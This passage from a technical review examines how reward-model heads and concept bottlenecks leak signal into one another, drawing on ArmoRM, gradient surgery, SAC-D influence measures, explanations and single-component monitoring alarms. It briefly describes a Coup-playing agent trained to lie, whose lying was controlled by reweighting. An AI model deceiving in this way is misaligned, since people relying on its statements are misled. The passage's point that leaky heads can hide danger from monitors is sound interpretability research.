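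The extra information comes from small differences between the probabilities. A detector's output depends on how far a picture lies from its decision boundary, so two pictures that are clearly not fours still get different values from the "four" detector. The "four" and "five" outputs had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the direction along which the pictures vary most. That direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

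*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives a simpler geometric account of leakage. Concept scores are projections of the input onto the detector's weight directions, and projections preserve some of the input's structure whatever the directions mean. In the digit experiments, even concepts defined by random planes captured much of that structure, and leakage grew with the number of these concepts.

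Independent training doesn't remove this information, because its detector is the same as in sequential training. It only prevents the final stage from learning to use it. Rounding each concept to yes or no keeps most of the information from reaching the final stage. Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage and task accuracy on images of objects. The ordinary concept model leaked 28.1% and solved almost the whole task. In a variant that passes only yes-or-no values to the final stage, the concept scores leaked just as much (28.2%), but task accuracy fell to 24.2%. Some information can still get through rounding, since a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more than expected in the digit experiments.

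For reward heads, such small differences matter only when a learned component, not a plain sum, combines the heads. Rounding could leave a collision reward of −2 or 0 intact, but it would discard real signal from a motor-torque penalty.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trained agents to cook together, with a concept layer in their policies rather than in a reward network. Stopping gradients after the concept layer gave about as much reward as joint training. Replacing the agents' concept estimates with the true values lowered performance very slightly, which the paper attributes to some leakage.

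### How strong the concept labels are

Raising λ, the weight on the concept labels, moves joint training towards sequential training, which Koh and colleagues describe as the limit as λ goes to infinity. Parisini and colleagues found in 2025 that leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, which is consistent with this. The part that shrinks is the signal that the final loss pushes into the heads, given by u/(K + λ). The differences between probabilities persist without that push, so they probably account for some of the leakage that remains.

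One of their examples has two concepts, and the answer is yes if either is present. At λ = 1, the first concept's scores already depended somewhat on the second concept and on the answer. At λ = 0.01, those scores strongly predicted both.

Stronger labels can also move the leakage elsewhere. In models that represent each concept as both a probability and a vector, raising λ reduced leakage in the probabilities, but the vectors held more information about the other concepts. The labels act only on the probabilities, while the final stage takes the vectors as input. A reward network could have the same problem if its labels act on the head outputs while another part of the system uses the layer below.

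### ArmoRM

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model for language with a frozen trunk and a stop-gradient after the heads. It has 19 linear heads for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. A second network, the gate, takes only the user's question as input and gives each head a nonnegative weight, with the weights summing to 1. The score is the weighted sum of the heads' adjusted outputs.

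The trunk comes from an earlier reward model, built on the language model Llama-3 8B, that learned from preferences between pairs of answers. The general formula for fitting the heads includes the trunk's parameters, but in the experiment Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept the trunk frozen. They stored its features, fitted the heads to them by ordinary linear regression, then froze the heads and trained the gate on preferences. The earlier preferences were therefore the only human or machine judgements that shaped the trunk, and the ratings for the 19 attributes did not affect it.

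Stopping gradients prevents one head's training from updating another, so the helpfulness head would be the same if the safety ratings didn't exist. Each head also learned only from the datasets that rated its attribute, about 30,000 examples for safety and 50,000 for code readability. On a question about code, the safety head is therefore scoring text unlike the text it learned from.

The trunk's features may still cause leakage. Preference training teaches a trunk to distinguish better answers from worse ones, which doesn't require it to represent honesty and helpfulness separately. ArmoRM's trunk evidently retained more information than its original single score used, because ArmoRM reached 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied the trunk. However, those scores measure agreement with preferences, not leakage.

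Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of the heads were highly correlated with the verbosity head. They corrected this after training by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity head from each of the others, chosen to make their correlation with verbosity zero on a reference dataset. The correlation penalties discussed earlier have the same target. The correction can create new dependence between the other heads. For example, if the helpfulness and coherence heads each have a correlation of 0.5 with verbosity and none with each other, they have a correlation of −0.33 with each other after the correction.

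The gate can also weight a head for the wrong reason. If the readability head carries signal about accuracy, the preference loss will raise its weight on questions where accuracy matters. Stopping gradients prevents the gate's training from putting that signal into the head, but the gate can still use what is already there. A large weight on readability is therefore weak evidence that readability decided the score. The weights also change with every question, so *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, doesn't reduce the gate to a single fixed direction.

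### The concept bottleneck reward model

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* has a similar structure, with ten concept heads and weights that depend on the question, but it doesn't stop gradients between the heads and the weights. The model is trained jointly on a concept loss and a preference loss, which count equally, so the preference loss can shape the concept heads. Both the heads and the weights come from one-layer networks on embeddings from LLaMA-2 7B. The paper describes no updates to LLaMA-2, but it doesn't state that the model was frozen.

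| Model | Trunk | Named heads | Weights on the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Preferences, before the heads existed | Attribute ratings | Preferences |
| Concept bottleneck reward model | No updates described | Concept labels and preferences | Preferences |

The preference loss creates little pressure toward leakage in this experiment, because the researchers computed the preference labels as a linear combination of concept scores from a language model. The named concepts therefore account for nearly everything in the preferences, which corresponds to an unnamed reward u close to zero. Real human preferences would probably depend more on things the ten concepts miss.

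The researchers mainly studied which concept labels to collect first. Choosing the most informative labels raised concept accuracy faster than choosing at random, while preference accuracy stayed about the same. Preference accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well the heads match their names. The researchers report no measure of leakage between the concepts. They do warn about "information leakage" from Llama-3 8B, but they mean that the model has probably seen the evaluation data during its own training.

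### Gradient surgery

Gradient surgery is a partial version of gradient stopping, which removes only the part of one head's gradient that conflicts with another's. Let g1 and g2 be the gradients of the monster and treasure losses with respect to the trunk. If their inner product is negative, the method replaces g2 with

g2 − (g1·g2 / |g1|²) g1

and may treat g1 in the same way. With g1 = (1, 0) and g2 = (−0.6, 0.8), the inner product is −0.6 and the new g2 is (0, 0.8). For a small step, the treasure update then no longer raises the monster loss on those training states. The monster head's output can still change on other states.

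If g2 is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the gradients don't conflict and the method changes neither, so the treasure labels still change the monster head. Gradient surgery therefore blocks only the cross-updates that raise another head's loss, even though those that lower it also carry one head's labels into another.

Gradient surgery also can't repair a trunk that is too narrow. At the point where training settles in the one-number trunk, the two losses have exactly opposite gradients, so surgery reduces both to zero and the heads remain identical.

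The experiments described earlier with PCGrad, a form of gradient surgery, and the related method CAGrad measured only performance and speed, not how much of one concern's signal remained in another head.

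## When does leakage do harm, and when is shared signal useful?

Leakage that cancels in the sum of the heads does not harm an agent that learns only from the total reward. It does harm when someone uses a head by itself, for example to change its weight, explain a decision or watch for danger. Some researchers argue that extra signal is worth having if it makes the whole model more accurate.

### Leakage that cancels

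If the monster head adds some function h of the state and the treasure head subtracts it, the total reward doesn't change, as the Monster–Treasure splits showed. So the agent learns the same policy as it would from perfect heads.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe the same ambiguity in statistical models that add up one function per input variable. In one of their examples, three variables had a direct effect on the output. A model that used those three had a test error of 0.528. Replacing one of them with a correlated variable that had no direct effect gave an error of 0.539. Each figure varied by about 0.01 between runs, so one could hardly tell from the predictions which explanation was right.

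The leakage in the guarded-treasure example doesn't cancel exactly, but it is just as harmless to the policy. The weight penalty there left the monster head with 0.725·x1 + 0.225·x2, where x1 and x2 measure how near the monster and the treasure are. The treasure head is the mirror image, 0.225·x1 + 0.725·x2. If nearness to the monster counts against the agent, the reward is the treasure head minus the monster head:

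0.5·x2 − 0.5·x1

This is exactly half the true reward, x2 − x1. Halving every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

Cancellation can fail in states outside the training set, because no label there constrains the sum of the heads. It can also fail if the learning algorithm processes each head separately. Soft actor-critic, for example, trains two copies of the value network and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating. Suppose the heads output 1.3 and 0.7 in one copy, and 0.9 and 1.1 in the other. The heads sum to 2 in both copies, but taking the lower value for each head gives 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan and colleagues found that it worked better to take every head from the copy with the lower total, as their method, SAC-D, does.

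### Changing or dropping a component's weight

If the monster head has weight w1 and the treasure head has weight w2, the total is wrong by (w1 − w2)·h, which is zero only where the weights are equal or the function h is zero. The table shows what happens to the guarded-treasure heads when an engineer changes the monster head's weight and leaves the treasure head's weight at 1.

| Weight on the monster head | Intended reward | Reward from the leaky heads |
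|---|---|---|
| 0 | x2 | 0.725·x2 + 0.225·x1 |
| 1 | x2 − x1 | 0.5·x2 − 0.5·x1 |
| 2 | x2 − 2·x1 | 0.275·x2 − 1.225·x1 |
| 4 | x2 − 4·x1 | −0.175·x2 − 2.675·x1 |

An engineer who wants a more cautious agent might double the monster weight. This subtracts the monster head a second time, including its 0.225 for each unit of x2, which also reduces the reward for approaching treasure. The engineer wanted the treasure to count half as much as the monster, but it counts only 22% as much. Above a weight of about 3.2, the agent loses reward by approaching treasure. Dropping the monster head instead gives the agent a reason to approach the monster, because the treasure head still adds 0.225 for each unit of nearness to it.

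*Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) changed a reward component's weight to control an agent's behaviour. The agent played Coup, a card game in which players can claim to hold cards they don't have. One network predicted separate values for winning, lying successfully, catching an opponent's lie and baiting opponents into wrong accusations. During training, only the value of winning affected the agent's choices. The researchers then varied the weight on lying from −5 to 5 and simulated 5,000 games at each setting. At a weight of 1, the agent lied up to 70% of the time and won less often. With negative weights, lying fell to nearly zero and the win rate barely changed.

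This result limits how much the lying head could have leaked. If it had contained a share c of the value of winning, a weight of −5 would have multiplied that value by 1 − 5c. At c = 0.2 the agent would have had no reason to win, and above that it would have tried to lose. A smaller leak could have gone unnoticed, because the agent would mostly still have ranked its honest moves in the same order. The paper's convergence proof doesn't rule out a smaller leak either, because it covers the weighted sum of the components but not a component whose weight is zero during training, as the weight on lying was.

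MacGlashan and colleagues used reweighting to help a simulated walker on a course with obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling outweighed the reward for moving forward, so the agent learned to stand still. They started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, which increased early progress over ten runs. If the progress head had held a quarter of the fall penalty, the agent would have started with about 26% of the penalty instead of 1%. The improvement suggests that most of the penalty was in its own head, although they didn't measure this.

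MacGlashan and colleagues point out that even a perfect value head can't predict what the agent will earn after it adapts to new weights, because the head estimates what the current policy will earn.

### Measuring which component drives the agent

SAC-D also comes with a measure of how much each component affects the agent's decisions, called influence. Write Q for the total value, Q_i for head i's output and w_i for its weight. The influence of component i is the size of the change in the gradient of Q with respect to the action when one leaves out Q_i. Because Q is a weighted sum, this is

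influence of i = λ·|w_i|·‖∇Q_i‖

where λ is a step size. A head therefore has a lot of influence if its output changes steeply with the action. A head with a large output that is the same for every action has none. The researchers usually divide each influence by the sum over all components, so that the shares add up to 1.

Leakage can make an important component appear to have no influence. Suppose moving towards the treasure raises the treasure value at a rate of 2 and lowers the monster value at a rate of 1. With equal weights, the treasure has two thirds of the influence and the monster one third. If half the treasure value leaks into the monster head, the two rates become +1 and 0. The agent behaves the same because the total rate is still 1, but the monster's measured influence falls from one third to zero.

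In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues found that the crash penalty had a large share of the influence early in training and a smaller share later. The rewards for good position, angle and speed kept a large share throughout. Several components never had much influence, and the researchers suggest that these might be unnecessary. If the heads leak, a component's signal can show up in another component's head, so an engineer could remove a component that matters.

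### Explaining a choice

A common way to explain an agent's choice is to compare two actions head by head, as in the Gopher example. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, call this a reward difference explanation. For agents with many heads, they add a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It lists the fewest advantages of the chosen action that together outweigh all its disadvantages, and the fewest disadvantages needed to show that each of those advantages is necessary.

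In the made-up example below, each number is the chosen action's value minus the alternative's. In the second row, 4 points of the disadvantage due to the monster appear in the treasure head's number.

| Heads | Treasure | Gold | Monster | Total | Shortest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +6 | +3 | −5 | +4 | Treasure outweighs the monster |
| Leaky | +2 | +3 | −1 | +4 | Gold outweighs the monster |

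The agent makes the same choice by the same margin, but the explanation names a different reason and shows a much smaller danger.

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested their heads in a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, where they could compute each component's exact value for comparison. With their training method, the heads' average error fell to nearly zero. They also proved that each component converges to its correct value when the values are stored in a table. These results provide little evidence about leakage through a shared trunk, because each component in the grid had its own linear network.

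Their tests also showed that a head can mislead without leaking. Under the Hybrid Reward Architecture, an agent in the cell next to the treasure kept walking into a wall. Its gold head predicted that it could still collect gold after any move that didn't end the game, which was true for an agent pursuing only gold but not for the agent actually playing. In Lunar Lander, heads in the same architecture failed the sign check without leaking, giving large positive values to components that can only be penalties. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified.

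In Lunar Lander, the researchers' own method explained the agent's decisions mostly by speed and distance from the landing pad, even near the ground, where they expected crash prevention to matter most. They concluded that the extra rewards for good flying dominated the agent's decisions. Leakage would produce the same explanations if the speed head had absorbed part of the crash penalty, which is plausible because fast descents often end in crashes. Overwriting the speed head with its true component would distinguish the two possibilities.

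Explaining agents through their reward components remains popular. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts ten works that explain agents through expected rewards, often by decomposing them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* found that bars showing each component's value helped non-experts understand the agent. Non-experts are unlikely to notice when a bar has the wrong label.

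Some recent methods depend less on learned heads. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward code so that it returns each component separately, and simulates a trajectory to predict the agent's rewards. Its components come from code, so heads can't leak into one another, but the simulation can still be wrong. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also shows when the agent expects each component's reward. This could help expose a leak, for instance if the monster component changes when the agent reaches an unguarded treasure.

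### Monitoring one concern

An engineer might set an alarm to go off when the monster head in the guarded-treasure example outputs more than 1. Suppose the monster is close (x1 = 1.5) and the treasure is far away (x2 = −1.5). The head outputs 0.75, so the alarm doesn't go off. If the monster is at a moderate distance (x1 = 0.8) and the treasure is very close (x2 = 2), the head outputs 1.03 and the alarm goes off even though the monster isn't close.

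The correct total doesn't help, because the alarm never uses the treasure head. The monster head also passes an accuracy check on the training states. The same problem affects any rule that limits one component, such as a cap on predicted collisions.

### The case for letting signal in

Espinosa Zarlenga considers some leakage necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, and argues that in practice the list nearly always is. Labels are expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. The aim should therefore be to control where the extra information goes.

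The main experiment used bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model learned to identify species from the true values of these concepts alone, which keeps leakage low. Another had 500 unnamed outputs alongside the concepts, and an additional loss trained it to predict the right species when given the true concept values. The model with unnamed outputs identified 73.3% of birds correctly, against 47.6% for the other. Both detected the named concepts about equally well, scoring 93.7 and 93.9 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

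The leaky model also used the concepts in much the same way. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models, and an average of 4.31 matched. Two low-leakage models trained from different random starts shared an average of 4.45. The model with extra outputs shared an average of only 2.01 without the additional loss.

These results are good evidence for adding unnamed outputs, but weaker evidence for putting extra signal in a named one. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the 500 outputs as leakage, although they don't make the names of the 22 concepts less accurate. Some models in the study held extra signal inside the named concepts and still responded well to corrections, but they represented each concept as a vector, which has room for both the concept and the extra signal. A reward head outputs one number, so correcting it also erases any extra signal it carries.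 The closest test used animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts, each represented by a single number. Models trained with the additional loss beat the low-leakage model at first, but their accuracy fell as the researchers corrected their concepts.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* makes a different case for sharing, based on reward models for language. Ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity are scarce, while preferences between two answers are plentiful. The method trains a preference head and several attribute heads on one trunk and adds their losses. The table shows scores on RewardBench, with 40,000 preference pairs and 20,000 rated answers.

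| Heads used for the score | Trained alone | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Preference head, 2-billion-parameter model | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Average of attribute heads, 2-billion-parameter model | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Average of attribute heads, 7-billion-parameter model | 66.0 | 79.9 |

With learned weights on the attribute heads, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0, slightly ahead of a 70-billion-parameter model at 88.8. An 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM at 90.4 using 20,000 rated examples, while ArmoRM used 585,400. Averaging two separately trained models, one for preferences and one for attributes, worked less well. When the researchers used these models to pick the best of many answers, the averaged pair did worse than a preference model alone because the attribute model was weak.

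As with ArmoRM, these scores don't show whether the verbosity head measures verbosity, because the attribute heads' scores would also rise if preference signal leaked into all of them. Something like this is part of the design, since the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the average of the attribute heads can't fall far below a multiple of the preference score. Another theorem states that joint training lowers the heads' prediction errors when there is enough data. Comparing each head with held-out ratings of its own attribute would show whether the heads became more accurate or only more alike.

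### What the two sides disagree about

The opposing view is that naming a head makes a claim about its output. A head called "monster" is supposed to output the monster's contribution to the reward, so a weight of 0.225 on the treasure makes the name false, even if the total reward is exactly right. Zhang and colleagues similarly urge restraint in calling additive models interpretable. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) also treats terms that cancel one another as a problem, because they hide what each input contributes.

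Both sides accept that extra signal can make a model more accurate. They disagree about whether it is enough for the whole model to predict well and respond sensibly to corrections, or whether each output must also match its name. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that claims about lost interpretability can't be tested unless critics define interpretability. This objection is weaker for reward heads, where the claim is specific and an experimenter can test it by moving only the treasure.

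They also disagree about what to do with reward that no named head covers. An unnamed head can capture it, as in the discussion of gradient stopping, but that head may then account for much of the model's performance. In the bird experiment, the unnamed outputs accounted for about 26 of the 73 percentage points of accuracy, which the named concepts can't explain.
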